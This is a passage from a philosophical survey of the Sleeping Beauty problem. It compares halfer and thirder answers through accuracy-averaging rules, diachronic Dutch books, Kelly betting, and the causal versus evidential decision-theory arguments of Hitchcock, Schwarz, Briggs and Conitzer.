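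Kim (2022), in *Sleeping beauty and the current chance evidential immodest dominance axiom*, argues that halfing fails even when the goal is to improve average accuracy, because it is dominated and thirding is not. A credence is dominated, roughly, if some alternative is sure to do better. Nothing dominates 1/2 in the simple sum above, since any other credence would increase the error in one of the two outcomes, Heads or Tails. Kim's conclusion therefore depends on a more elaborate standard of dominance, which a halfer could question.

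### Schwarz's case for averaging

A defence of averaging must rely on something other than the score. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, looks for one in how beliefs should change over time. He asks which plan for revising her beliefs Beauty should prefer on Sunday if she wants to maximise the expected accuracy of her later beliefs, given her Sunday credences. Hilary Greaves and David Wallace proved that for ordinary learning, the best plan by this standard is to conditionalise.

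Beauty cannot follow the ordinary plan, because she may wake up twice. If only her Monday beliefs mattered, she should plan to wake up certain that it was Monday, with credence 1/2 in Heads. But after Tails, she would wake up on Tuesday with the same certainty and be badly wrong. Schwarz concludes that a good plan must take both awakenings into account, and that they should share the weight of the Tails outcome, which gives weights of 1/2 for Monday after Heads and 1/4 for each Tails day. As Lewis also held, Beauty should then wake with credence 1/2 in Heads and 3/4 that it is Monday, and she should raise her credence in Heads to 2/3 if she learns that it is Monday.

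Schwarz's main reason for averaging comes from a different story. Fred lives on a planet called Sunday with two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and recreate him on Monday. If a fair coin lands Tails, the machine will also create a copy on Tuesday. If errors add up, Fred should plan for his credence in Tails to rise from 1/2 to 2/3 overnight. Schwarz thinks this is wrong and would have strange consequences in physics. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people frequently split into several successors, so someone undecided about this interpretation would have to become more and more confident of it without seeing any relevant evidence.

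He also objects that adding up accuracy can make splitting attractive in itself. If accuracy scores are positive, a crowd of people with very inaccurate beliefs could have a higher total than one person with very accurate beliefs, while if the scores are negative, one person with inaccurate beliefs could outscore a crowd with accurate ones. Using totals rather than averages would therefore make the demands of rationality depend on where someone put the zero on the scale, which would be odd.

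The story of Fred helps halfers less than it seems to. After Heads, Fred does not exist on Tuesday's moon, whereas Beauty exists on Tuesday but is asleep. Schwarz notes this difference in a footnote and says that Fred's evidence arguably supports Heads to degree 1/2. Someone could therefore share his reaction to Fred and still add up the errors in Beauty's case, much as Kierland and Monton treat duplicates differently from repeated awakenings.

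Schwarz also agrees with the thirders about Beauty's evidence. Her knowledge of the experiment supports the four combinations of Heads or Tails with Monday or Tuesday equally. Being awake rules out Heads and Tuesday, which leaves three equally supported possibilities, only one of which involves Heads. He thinks she should nevertheless have credence 1/2 in Heads, because rational belief depends on what a person believed before as well as on her present evidence.

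### Which later beliefs to average

Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, objects that Schwarz's rule depends on details that should not matter. Schwarz assumes that the experimenters erase Beauty's memory only after Tails. In Lewis's description, they erase her Monday memories however the coin lands. After Heads, she then wakes on Wednesday with no memories since Sunday, so she forms her Wednesday beliefs directly from her Sunday ones. The rule therefore divides the weight of Heads between Monday and Wednesday, 1/4 each. The three possible awakenings during the experiment now have equal weight, so her credence in Heads during the experiment is 1/3.

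Elga's description changes the figure again. His drug makes Beauty forget every awakening, so after Tails she also reaches Wednesday with only her Sunday memories. Heads now has two later beliefs with weight 1/4 each, and Tails has three with weight 1/6 each. Beauty's credence in Heads during the experiment should therefore be 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/6 + 1/6), which is 3/7.

| When Beauty forgets | Credence in Heads under Schwarz's rule |
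|---|---|
| Monday night, only after Tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 |
| Monday night, whatever the outcome (Lewis) | 1/3 |
| After every awakening (Elga) | 3/7 |

This is a serious objection. Beauty knows during the experiment that it isn't Wednesday, and she will know when it is. What she will remember on Wednesday should make no difference to what she believes during the experiment.

The problem gets worse with more awakenings. Suppose that after Tails, Beauty wakes on a million days and forgets each one, but the experimenters tell her the date as soon as she wakes on every day except Monday and Tuesday. Schwarz's rule divides the weight of Tails among all million awakenings, though she can distinguish almost all of them from her present one. By this rule, she should be about 99.9998% confident on Monday that the coin landed Heads.

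Ackermans suggests that a halfer should average only over awakenings that Beauty cannot tell apart. This gives 1/2 in all of these cases and seems a clear improvement, but it covers only the beliefs she has immediately on waking. Suppose that the experimenters will later tell her whether it is Monday, and that on Sunday she also cares how accurate she will be after they tell her. If she weights both stages equally and uses the squared-error score, her best credence in Heads on waking is about 0.42, which is neither the halfer's 1/2 nor the thirder's 1/3. Adding up the errors instead of averaging them gives 1/3 with or without the later stage.

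Schwarz could insist that each revision of her beliefs should be judged only by the beliefs it directly produces. He limits his averaging rule in this way because averaging over whole lives has absurd results. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you will die soon after waking or live for many years. Averaging over all your future beliefs would favour waking up confident that you will die soon, because in that case your one belief would make up the whole average. But he also says he is inclined to judge a revision by the whole future course of a person's beliefs, and admits that he has no general rule for doing so. Without one, it is hard to say why the later stage should not count.

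Ackermans also questions why we should average at all. As of Sunday, Beauty is just as likely to experience Monday after Heads as either of the Tails days, and she would spend as long in each. If she cares about the accuracy of her future beliefs, it is hard to see why she should discount the beliefs she would have after Tails. This seems right if she values accuracy at each awakening separately, but a halfer might say that she wants to be accurate overall in whichever run takes place.

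Schwarz's rule also recommends different credences in cases where Beauty has the same evidence. In Cian Dorr's version, Beauty wakes on both days however the coin lands, but after Heads the drug is weaker, so her memories of Monday return a minute after she wakes on Tuesday. During that minute, all four combinations of day and outcome seem equally likely. If no memories return, she can rule out Tuesday after Heads, which leaves her with credence 1/3 in Heads. Schwarz accepts 1/3 here but still recommends 1/2 in the original experiment, because in Dorr's version the coin does not affect how many times she wakes. Ackermans raises a similar challenge with a version in which Beauty has dreams.

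### One probability model with two answers

Perhaps the two counts belong to different descriptions of what Beauty knows. In 2016, Teddy Seidenfeld and his co-authors built a probability model of what she knows at each point in the experiment, using ordinary conditionalisation and no special rules for self-locating beliefs. They found that halfers and thirders reach different conclusions because they make different modelling assumptions. They also used the model to work out fair prices for bets during the experiment.

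An example shows how an assumption about evidence can have this effect. Suppose the experimenters light Beauty's room in one of ten colours, chosen at random, and she wakes to find it red. She takes her evidence to be that she sees a red room at least once during the run. After Heads, the chance of this is 1/10. If the experimenters keep the same colour for both days after Tails, the chance is again 1/10, and her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. If they choose a new colour at random each day, the chance after Tails is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so her credence in Heads falls to 0.1/0.29, about 0.34.

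More generally, let c be the chance that, after Tails, the other awakening would give her exactly the same experience as this one. On this way of treating her evidence, her credence in Heads should be 1/(3 − c). This is 1/2 if her experience is certain to repeat and close to 1/3 if a repeat is very unlikely.

*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, a forum post, considers the extreme case in which Beauty is an AI whose entire state of mind and experiences on Monday are repeated exactly on Tuesday. It argues that "today" then does not refer to a single day, so thirders cannot treat "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" as rival possibilities, and her credence in Heads should be 1/2. The post also allows for intermediate cases, in which her experiences partly identify the day.

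Thirders can reject this description of the evidence and say that Beauty learns that the room is red *now*. Their rule gives her a credence of 1/3 in Heads whether or not the colour changes between days. The alternative is also awkward, because if the experimenters choose a new colour each day, Beauty can be sure before she opens her eyes that her credence in Heads will fall from 1/2 to 0.34, whichever colour she sees. Conitzer's two-coin example raised the same difficulty for the Halfer Rule.

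Others have also tried to fit the problem into standard probability theory. Barlow (2025), in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers*, suggests that the usual model of a random experiment assumes an observer who exists before it starts. He constructs a framework that obeys the standard axioms and allows precise comparisons between the main approaches to cases where the outcome affects how many observers there are. Milano, in *Bayesian Beauty*, argues that a correct representation within the standard Bayesian framework favours the thirder, whose credences then satisfy the usual principles of rationality. For this argument to succeed, the thirder's model must both obey the axioms of probability and correctly represent what Beauty learns when she wakes. Halfers have disputed the second condition from the beginning.

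## Sure-loss bets offered at each awakening

A sure loss might settle the question that the averages left open, because if Beauty ends a run poorer whichever way the coin lands, nobody has to decide whether to count awakenings or runs. In 2004 the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a diachronic Dutch book of this kind against halfers. It combines one bet that Beauty makes on Sunday with another that the bookmaker offers her at every awakening.

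### Hitchcock's bets

On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins $15.01 if the coin lands Tails and loses $15 if it lands Heads. Each time she wakes, she can take a bet that wins $10.01 if the coin landed Heads and loses $10 if it landed Tails. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer 2015) sets out the same bets in round numbers. The extra cent in each bet makes it slightly better than fair for a halfer, so she has a reason to accept.

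| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$15.00 | +$15.01 |
| Monday | +$10.01 | −$10.00 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −$10.00 |
| Total | −$4.99 | −$4.99 |

A halfer has credence 1/2 in Heads both on Sunday and on waking. Taken by itself, each bet is worth half a cent to her on average, so she accepts it every time and loses $4.99.

A thirder accepts the Sunday bet as well, because her credence on Sunday is also 1/2. When she wakes, the second bet is worth

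1/3 × $10.01 − 2/3 × $10 = −$3.33

to her, and she refuses it. She is left with one nearly fair bet on Tails, which she may well win.

The method works for a range of stakes. If Beauty risks S dollars on Sunday and W dollars at each awakening, she loses after Heads when S is more than W, and after Tails when S is less than 2W, ignoring the extra cents. She therefore loses either way when S is between W and 2W. When W is $10, a Sunday stake of $15 makes the two losses equal because it is halfway between $10 and $20.

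Other credences also expose Beauty to a sure loss. Suppose she bets $7 on Tails at even odds on Sunday and wakes with credence 0.4 in Heads. At each awakening, she will accept a bet that wins $6 on Heads and loses $4 on Tails. She loses $1 after Heads (6 − 7) and $1 after Tails, when she makes the waking bet twice (7 − 8). If her waking credence in Heads is 1/4, the bookmaker reverses both bets. On Sunday she bets $5 on Heads at even odds, and at each awakening she accepts a bet that wins $2 on Tails and loses $6 on Heads. She again loses $1 either way.

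In general, let p be her waking credence in Heads, and let her waking bet win (1 − p)w dollars on Heads and lose pw on Tails. The bookmaker needs a Sunday stake between (1 − p)w and 2pw. Such a stake exists if p is above 1/3, and if p is below 1/3 he can reverse the bets. At exactly 1/3 the two limits are equal, so no stake works. So if Beauty judges each bet by itself, these bets count against every credence except 1/3, not just against 1/2.

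The Sunday bet adds little to the average loss, however. Without it, a halfer who accepts the waking bets gains about $10 after Heads and loses $20 after Tails, an average loss of about $5. The Sunday bet spreads that loss evenly over the two outcomes. Hitchcock's set of bets therefore loses money for the same reason as the overpriced tickets, which is that Beauty makes twice as many bets after Tails. It improves on the tickets in one way, because it loses money in every run and so the argument doesn't need to appeal to a long series.

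### What the bookmaker may know

A bookmaker who has seen how a coin landed can take money from people whose credences are faultless. Hitchcock therefore requires that the bookmaker use no information that Beauty lacks. Hitchcock's bets meet this condition because the bookmaker makes the same offer at every awakening and doesn't need to know the day. Hitchcock suggests that the bookmaker could go through the experiment with Beauty, sleeping when she sleeps and taking the same drug. The bookmaker would then not know whether he had already sold her a bet at an earlier awakening.

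The rule matters because the computer scientist Joseph Halpern had defended a Dutch book against thirders. On Sunday, the bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that wins $15 on Heads and loses $15 on Tails. On Monday, he offers her a bet that wins $10 on Tails and loses $20 on Heads, which is fair at a credence of 1/3 in Heads. If she accepts both, she loses $5 whichever way the coin lands.

But the bookmaker has to make the second offer only on Monday. If he repeats it on Tuesday, Beauty wins $20 after Tails and finishes $5 ahead. If she knows that he will come only on Monday, his arrival tells her what day it is. Her credence in Heads is then 1/2, so the bet is worth −$5 to her and she turns it down. He can be sure of his profit only if she wrongly expects the same offer on both days. Zhang (2026) defends the halfer position in *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* but accepts that Hitchcock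 refuted this Dutch book by showing that it involves deception.

The key question is whether Beauty knows when the offers will come. A clerk who didn't know the date could be told to open an envelope at the first awakening only, and Beauty would still be misled if she expected a second. A bookmaker who knew the date would have no advantage if he promised her the same offer at every awakening and kept his promise.

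This also explains how thirders can violate the Reflection Principle without being vulnerable to van Fraassen's Dutch book. That book requires a bet on Sunday and exactly one later bet, made while Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3. If she knows that the only later bet will come on Monday, her credence will not be 1/3 when she gets the offer. Milano likewise argues that diachronic Dutch books do not threaten the thirder.

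A bookmaker can fairly use the date if he tells Beauty what it is. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, have serious worries about Hitchcock's argument, including that a halfer who follows evidential decision theory will refuse the waking bet. They construct a new Dutch book argument for 1/3, in which the bookmaker tells Beauty that it is Monday before he offers the second bet. With stakes like Hitchcock's, she would bet $15 on Tails at even odds on Sunday, then accept a bet on Monday that wins $10 on Heads and loses $20 on Tails. A halfer who follows Lewis has credence 2/3 in Heads after learning that it is Monday, so she considers the second bet fair, and she loses $5 either way. She makes exactly two bets however the coin lands, so the loss doesn't come from an extra bet.

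As Conitzer notes, this Dutch book works against some halfers whichever decision theory they follow, but it does not work against double halfers. Their credence in Heads stays at 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday, so they refuse the second bet. The Dutch book is therefore a good argument against Lewis's 2/3, but it would need further support to be an argument for 1/3.

### Odds that should not follow credence

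Bradley and Leitgeb answered Hitchcock in 2006 by denying that Beauty's credence should follow her fair betting odds. They argued that people should bet at their credence only if the size and number of the bets don't depend on the outcome, a condition they thought the literature had overlooked.

A bet with no sleep or memory loss shows how this can happen. A stranger tosses a fair coin where you can't see it, and offers you a ticket for q dollars that pays $1 if it landed Heads. You know that if it landed Tails he has secretly doubled the bet, so that you will owe him 2q. Your credence in Heads is 1/2, and nobody would dispute it. The expected value of accepting is

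1/2 × (1 − q) + 1/2 × (−2q) = (1 − 3q)/2

which is zero when q is 1/3. If you looked only at your credence and paid 50 cents, you would be making a mistake about the bet and not about the coin.

The stranger could also use Hitchcock's figures, letting you bet $15 on Tails and then offering a $10 bet on Heads that he secretly doubles if the coin lands Tails. If you accept both at even odds, you lose about $5 either way, even though your credence was right throughout. So a sure loss with this pattern of payments does not prove that a credence of 1/2 is wrong.

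Bovens and Rabinowicz (2010), in *The Puzzle of the Hats*, describe a related case in which the outcome affects whether you get to bet. You have credence 1/2 that it will snow at noon tomorrow, and a friend could drive to the bookmaker's in the morning and spend $2 on a ticket that pays you $4 if it snows. Snow is likely to follow a cold night, and after a cold night the car probably won't start. Suppose the car has a 1 in 5 chance of starting if snow is coming and a 4 in 5 chance if it isn't. Your friend is then more likely to buy the ticket if it is going to lose. Given that she buys it, the chance of snow is only 1/5, so you should authorise her to pay at most 80 cents.

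In the puzzle, three players act in the interest of their group. Each wears a white or black hat, chosen by the toss of a fair coin, and sees only the other two hats. Before the lights go on, each player has credence 3/4 that the hats are not all the same colour. Afterwards, at least one player will see two matching hats, and her credence drops to 1/2 because whether all three match now depends only on her own hat. A bookmaker first sells the group, for $3, a ticket that pays $4 if the hats are not all the same colour. She then offers to buy one such ticket for $2 from any player who will sell. If the players bet at their credences, the group loses $1 whatever the colours are.

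Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude that a player who sees two matching hats should not offer to sell. If the hats are not all the same, she is the only player who sees a matching pair, and the bookmaker will certainly buy from her. If they are all the same, all three players step forward, and the bookmaker picks her with a chance of only 1/3. Given that the sale goes through, the probability that the hats are not all the same is

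(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

so she should want $3 for the ticket and not $2. None of the players has an irrational credence, and they avoid the loss by letting their betting rates differ from their credences.

In Beauty's own experiment, even thirders have to accept a case where her betting odds differ from her credence. On Sunday, when everyone agrees that her credence in Heads is 1/2, the experimenters could ask her to place a standing order for a $1 ticket on Heads at every awakening. She should pay no more than a third of a dollar per ticket, as with the policy of always buying. The forum post *Beauty and the Bets* argues that halfers should also bet on these terms during the experiment, and that people call them "thirder odds" only by historical accident.

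### Whether Beauty is making a doubled bet

A thirder can reply that Beauty faces a different bet from the stranger's when she wakes. The stranger's customer makes one choice, which costs her twice as much after Tails. Beauty risks $10 with each choice, however the coin landed. After Tails, another $10 is at stake, but she decides about it at a different awakening. If she has credence 1/2 in Heads and considers only what her present choice will cause, she should accept. The standing order does not help the halfer here, because it commits Beauty to both tickets at once.

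Rees holds that the stake does double, because Beauty can pass through both Tails awakenings and bet at each. In his account, the probabilities of the three situations add up to 1.5, which is also the average number of awakenings per run. He contrasts this with the case of Dr. Evil, a villain who worries that he may be a brain in a vat with exactly Dr. Evil's experiences. If there is such a brain, neither it nor the villain will go on to be the other, and Rees thinks that odds and credence agree in that case.

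Before the run, Beauty has a chance of 1/2 of experiencing each of the three situations at some time, and these chances add up to 1.5. On waking, she is in exactly one of the situations, so her credences about where she is *now* have to add up to 1. Rees has shown that she can expect to make more bets after Tails, but it remains unclear why this should double the stake on the bet she is being offered.

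In *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz agrees with the thirders that a halfer who judges her bets by their effects should accept them. He denies that the resulting loss makes her irrational, and argues from a two-person game. Each person has a box, and a fair coin is tossed once. Both boxes contain $60 if it lands Heads and nothing if it lands Tails. If you open your box, you keep any money inside. If you open it and it is empty, you pay $40, and you pay another $40 if the other person opens an empty box.

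| | The other person opens | The other person does not open |
|---|---|---|
| You open | −$10 | +$10 |
| You do not open | −$20 | $0 |

The table gives your average result. Whatever the other person does, you are $10 better off if you open your box. Suppose you can first buy insurance for $65 that pays $140 if the boxes are empty. This is worth $5 on average, so you buy it. If you both reason this way, then after Heads you gain $60 from the boxes and lose $65 on the insurance, and after Tails you gain $75 on the insurance and lose $80 from the boxes. You are sure to lose $5, even though your credence in Heads was 1/2, as it should have been.

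Schwarz thinks Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday are in the same position as these two players. Each would be better off if neither accepted, but neither controls what the other does. A commenter on his post objected that the players are different people, while Beauty loses her own money both times. Schwarz replied that the rules of the game already charge each player for the other's choice, so the payments are the same in both cases. His reply seems right about the choice at each awakening. The result is still uncomfortable for the halfer, because on Sunday she can foresee that she will follow a policy she would pay to prevent.

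Zhang suggests another defense for such a halfer. If she sees on Sunday that the waking bets will cost her money, she can refuse to take part in the experiment, so her loss is not guaranteed. But almost any victim of a Dutch book could save her money by avoiding the bookmaker, and doing so would not remove whatever fault the bets revealed. Zhang also argues that causal decision theory is the wrong theory for Beauty to use, and offers this as one of several arguments for a credence of 1/2.

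Whether Beauty's case is the kind Bradley and Leitgeb had in mind depends on whether one considers the whole run or a single choice. Over a whole run, a policy of accepting pays exactly what the stranger's doubled bet pays, so Bradley and Leitgeb are right that her losses do not show her credence to be wrong. At a single awakening, she risks only $10, unless she has some reason to treat the two acceptances as one decision. A halfer who wants to use Bradley and Leitgeb's criticism of Hitchcock has to say what that reason is, and neither the fairness of the coin nor the number of awakenings provides one. Draper and Pust also find the criticism unconvincing.

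### Betting a fraction of one's wealth

All of these calculations assume that Beauty wants the highest expected payout. Abramowitz (2025), in *The Sleeping Beauty Problem: Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder*, objects that this is the wrong goal for someone who bets repeatedly with the same money. He borrows an example from Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, in which your stake grows by 50% if a fair coin lands Heads and shrinks by 40% if it lands Tails. Each bet gains 5% on average. But if you keep betting the whole amount, one Heads and one Tails multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and in the long run you will almost certainly lose nearly all of it.

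In his version of the experiment, Beauty may bet any fraction of her wealth at even odds, once on Sunday and again at each awakening. She never learns how much she has, so she has to name a fraction and not an amount. Let a be the fraction she bets on Tails on Sunday and b the fraction she bets on Tails at each awakening. Her expected wealth at the end of a run, as a multiple of what she started with, is

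1/2 × (1 − a)(1 − b) + 1/2 × (1 + a)(1 + b)²

which is highest when a and b are both 1. If she bets everything every time, she ends with eight times her money after Tails and nothing after Heads, for an average of four times. Over many runs she is certain to go bankrupt.

Abramowitz wants her to maximise the rate at which her wealth grows over a long series. About half the runs will be Heads runs, so he considers one run of each kind, which together multiply her wealth by

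(1 − a)(1 + a) × (1 − b)(1 + b)²

The first part is 1 − a², so she should bet nothing on Sunday. The logarithm of the second part is log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b). Its slope is zero when 2/(1 + b) = 1/(1 − b), which gives b = 1/3. Betting a third of her wealth on Tails at each awakening multiplies her wealth by 2/3 × (4/3)² = 32/27 over the two runs, which is growth of about 9% per run.

He infers a belief from this stake using the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest. At even odds, the fraction of wealth to bet is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, so a stake of 1/3 corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for Tails and 1/3 for Heads. His first theorem is that Beauty maximises the growth of her wealth if she is a thirder and chooses her stakes by the Kelly criterion.

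His second theorem is that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts a bet only if it would make her wealth grow by this standard. Let h and t be the numbers by which the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth after Heads and after Tails, and let H and T be the corresponding numbers for one waking bet. On Sunday she accepts only if h × t is more than 1. On waking she has credence 1/3 in Heads, so she accepts only if H × T² is more than 1. If she accepts both bets, h × t × H × T² is therefore more than 1. A Dutch book would need h × H and t × T² both to be less than 1, which would make the same product less than 1.

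A halfer who judges each waking bet by itself accepts any bet for which H × T is more than 1, where H and T are the factors by which the bet multiplies her wealth on Heads and on Tails. Abramowitz constructs a set of bets that she accepts but that lose her money however the coin lands. With his fractions rounded to leave a small margin, a Sunday bet doubles her wealth on Tails and loses 34% of it on Heads. A bet at each awakening gains 50% on Heads and loses 33% on Tails. She accepts both, since 0.66 × 2 = 1.32 and 1.5 × 0.67 = 1.005. After Heads she has 0.66 × 1.5 = 0.99 of her original wealth, and after Tails, when she wakes twice, she has 2 × 0.67² = 0.90.

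The mathematics is sound, but the stake of 1/3 does not reveal whether she has credence 1/3 or 1/2. A halfer who counts both of the bets she makes after Tails wants to maximise

1/2 × log(1 − b) + 1/2 × 2 log(1 + b)

A thirder who counts only the present bet wants to maximise

1/3 × log(1 − b) + 2/3 × log(1 + b)

Both are the function log(1 − b) + 2 log(1 + b), multiplied by 1/2 in the first case and by 1/3 in the second, so they have the same best stake. Abramowitz found that stake by the halfer's method, which gives equal weight to Heads runs and Tails runs and counts two bets after Tails. He then inferred a belief from the stake using a formula for a single bet. He got 1/3 because that formula omits the second bet, so the probability has to account for it.

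His book against halfers depends on the same choice. A halfer who counts both Tails bets accepts a bet only if H × T² is more than 1, as the thirder does. For the waking bet above, the product is 1.5 × 0.67² = 0.67, so she refuses it. The proof of his second theorem shows that she, too, is safe from a sure loss.

Abramowitz also thinks that his standard undermines Hitchcock's original book, because no rational bettor would accept a nearly fair bet without comparing its size to her wealth. Someone who keeps making even-odds bets of the same size on a fair coin will eventually go bankrupt, but Hitchcock's bookmaker needs at most three bets. The objection also matters less as the stakes shrink. Suppose Beauty has $10,000. By Abramowitz's own test, a halfer who considers one waking bet at a time will risk $10 on Heads if she stands to win slightly more than $10.01, and on Sunday she will risk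 $15 on Tails if she stands to win $15.03. If the bookmaker offers prizes of $10.03 for each waking bet and $15.03 for the Sunday bet, she accepts every bet and loses $4.97 whichever way the coin lands.

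## How one betting policy fits two different beliefs

The Kelly stake of one third suited both a halfer who counted two bets after Tails and a thirder who counted only the bet in front of her. Ordinary bets behave in the same way. Suppose that some act, at each awakening, gains Beauty h dollars if the coin landed Heads and t dollars if it landed Tails. Either number may be negative, and doing nothing gains her $0. The policy of always doing it brings in h in a Heads run and 2t in a Tails run, so its ex ante expected payout is

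1/2 × h + 1/2 × 2t = h/2 + t

But Beauty has to choose at each awakening. The value she then puts on the act depends on her credence in Heads and on whether she counts only the t dollars the act brings in now or also the t dollars from the other Tails awakening.

### Four ways to value one bet

As with the tickets on Heads, a causal decision theorist counts t once, because acting now does not cause her to act on the other day. An evidential decision theorist counts it twice, because if she acts now, she expects to act on both Tails days.

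| Beauty | Value she puts on the act | Most she will pay for a $1 ticket on Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Causal thirder | h/3 + 2t/3 | 1/3 of a dollar |
| Evidential halfer | h/2 + t | 1/3 of a dollar |
| Causal halfer | h/2 + t/2 | 1/2 of a dollar |
| Evidential thirder | h/3 + 4t/3 | 1/5 of a dollar |

The evidential halfer values each act at its ex ante payout. The causal thirder values every act at two thirds of that payout, so she also ranks them all correctly. The causal halfer gives Tails half the weight it should have. The evidential thirder gives it twice the weight it should have, because her credence of 2/3 already allows for the second awakening and she then counts its winnings as well.

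Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, credits Frank Arntzenius with anticipating a version of Hitchcock's bets in 2002, along with the halfer's way of avoiding them. Arntzenius compared Beauty to a player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Draper and Pust had the same worry about Hitchcock's waking bet, which an evidential halfer turns down because she expects it to win about $10 after Heads and lose about $20 after Tails.

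The evidential thirder is less fortunate. Briggs constructs a Dutch book against her in which the Sunday bet wins $15.02 on Heads and loses $14.99 on Tails, and the bet at each awakening loses $19.99 on Heads and wins $5.01 on Tails. When she wakes, she values the second bet at

1/3 × (−$19.99) + 2/3 × $10.02 = about 2 cents

and accepts it. After Heads she has won $15.02 and lost $19.99. After Tails she has lost $14.99 and won $5.01 twice. She is $4.97 poorer either way. The other three kinds of Beauty all refuse the waking bet.

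Briggs also proves that nobody who bets as the causal thirder and the evidential halfer do can fall victim to a Dutch book. To see why in the basic experiment, we can add a second woman who stays awake throughout and has credence 1/2 in Heads all along. Whenever the bookmaker plans to offer Beauty a waking bet that pays h on Heads and t on Tails, he offers this woman a single bet that pays h on Heads and 2t on Tails. She accepts it if h/2 + t is positive, which is also when Beauty accepts hers, so the two finish every run with the same amount of money. Each bet the second woman accepts has a positive average value by the same probabilities, so her bets together do too. This means that neither her bets nor Beauty's can lose money both after Heads and after Tails.

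The proof assumes that Beauty bets the same way at awakenings she cannot tell apart, that accepting a bet is no evidence about the coin, and that accepting one brings her nothing beyond the stated winnings. Briggs concludes that causal decision theorists should be thirders and evidential decision theorists should be halfers.

This is a problem for the third step of the inference from best policy to correct belief, where we look for the credence that would make the best policy the best one to follow, because there are two such credences. More generally, if Beauty will pay at most q dollars for a $1 ticket on Heads, her credence in Heads is q if she follows causal decision theory and 2q/(1 + q) if she follows evidential decision theory. A price of 1/3 means a credence of 1/3 or 1/2, and a price of 1/5 means 1/5 or 1/3. We can therefore use the best policy to test a belief only in combination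 with a decision theory. If the combination gives the wrong policy, the fault may lie in the belief or the decision theory. Even if it gives the right policy, both may be wrong in ways that cancel out.

### The causal thirder in additive games

Conitzer proves that the causal thirder's choices match the best policy in every additive game, not just for simple tickets on one coin. A game is additive if Beauty's actions change neither her later awakenings nor her later information, and if her total payout is a sum of separate contributions from each action. The second condition means that switching actions on Tuesday makes the same difference to her total whatever she does on Monday. She may have different information at different awakenings, for instance because the rooms have different colours.

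According to his Proposition 1, a thirder who follows causal decision theory always maximises her ex ante expected payout in additive games, but a halfer who follows it fails to do so in some of them.

To see why the first part is true, suppose that Beauty wakes in a red room. By the thirder's rule, her credence in an outcome r is proportional to its chance, P(r), times the number of red-room awakenings it leads to, n(r). She divides that credence equally among those awakenings. Each red-room awakening in a run with outcome r therefore gets credence

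P(r) / sum of P(s) × n(s)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. The sum is the same for every red-room awakening, and nothing Beauty does can change it. So when she looks for the action with the highest expected payout, she is in effect weighting what each action would bring in at each awakening by P(r).

Calculating a policy's ex ante payout involves the same weights, because each awakening in a run with outcome r happens with probability P(r). In the red room, Beauty therefore maximises a quantity proportional to what her red-room choices contribute to the ex ante payout. In an additive game, that payout is the sum of such contributions, one for each kind of information she might have, so she maximises the total by maximising each contribution.

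In the basic experiment, a halfer starts with a credence in each outcome r proportional to P(r) alone. She divides it equally among the n(r) awakenings that r leads to, so each gets a share proportional to P(r)/n(r). The more awakenings an outcome leads to, the less each one counts in her decision, although each is still just as likely to happen.

Conitzer proves the second part with an example. In the basic experiment, Beauty chooses Left or Right at each awakening. Left pays $3 if the coin landed Heads, Right pays $2 if it landed Tails, and a wrong choice pays nothing.

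| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante expected payout | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Value to a causal thirder | $1.00 | $1.33 |
| Value to an evidential halfer | $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Value to a causal halfer | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Value to an evidential thirder | $1.00 | $2.67 |

Only the causal halfer chooses Left, which costs her an average of 50 cents per run. Her choice doesn't depend on how she divides her credence in Tails between Monday and Tuesday, since Right pays the same on both days.

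The evidential thirder chooses correctly here, but only because her double weight for Tails favours Right. An anonymous reviewer of Conitzer's paper suggested raising the prize for Left to $5. Left then has an ex ante payout of $2.50, against $2 for Right, but she values Left at $1.67 and Right still at $2.67. She therefore wrongly chooses Right, while the other three choose Left.

The proposition also explains why no version of Hitchcock's method works against causal thirders. Suppose that Beauty knows in advance which bets she will face, that her bets affect neither one another nor her awakenings, and that awakenings she can't tell apart come with the same bet. The bets then form an additive game. She could refuse every bet and get exactly $0. She does at least this well on average, so she cannot be certain to lose.

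It is less clear how far this supports 1/3. Additivity is a substantial restriction, and in games without it a causal thirder can do badly for reasons unrelated to her credence. Conitzer cannot rule out that some other natural class of games would favour halfers, though he doubts it would be as well motivated. He also grants that a halfer can say that, once awake, she should act on the beliefs she has then and stop caring about the average computed on Sunday. In additive games, a causal thirder who acts on her waking beliefs also does best by the Sunday average. Conitzer calls this a nice property but expects committed halfers to accept not having it.

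### Where evidential halfers go wrong

The evidential halfer has done as well as the causal thirder so far, but Conitzer's proposition does not extend to her. Conitzer describes an additive game with a three-sided coin that lands Heads, Tails or Edge, each with probability 1/3. A blue room and a green room represent the two kinds of information Beauty may have when she wakes. She wakes once in the blue room after Heads, once in the green room after Tails, and once in each after Edge. Left pays $3 after Heads or Tails and nothing after Edge, while Right pays $2 at each awakening after Edge and nothing otherwise.

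Always choosing Left pays 2/3 × $3 = $2 on average, and always choosing Right pays 1/3 × $4 = $1.33. If Beauty wakes in the blue room, she can rule out Tails, and she has credence 1/2 in Heads and 1/2 in Edge. If she is a causal decision theorist, she values Left at $1.50 and Right at $1, so she chooses Left. If she is an evidential decision theorist, she takes choosing Right now as strong evidence that she also chooses Right in the green room, because she faces exactly the same problem there. She therefore values Right at 1/2 × $4 = $2 and prefers it to Left. She would reason the same way in the green room, so she ends up always choosing Right, which is the worse policy.

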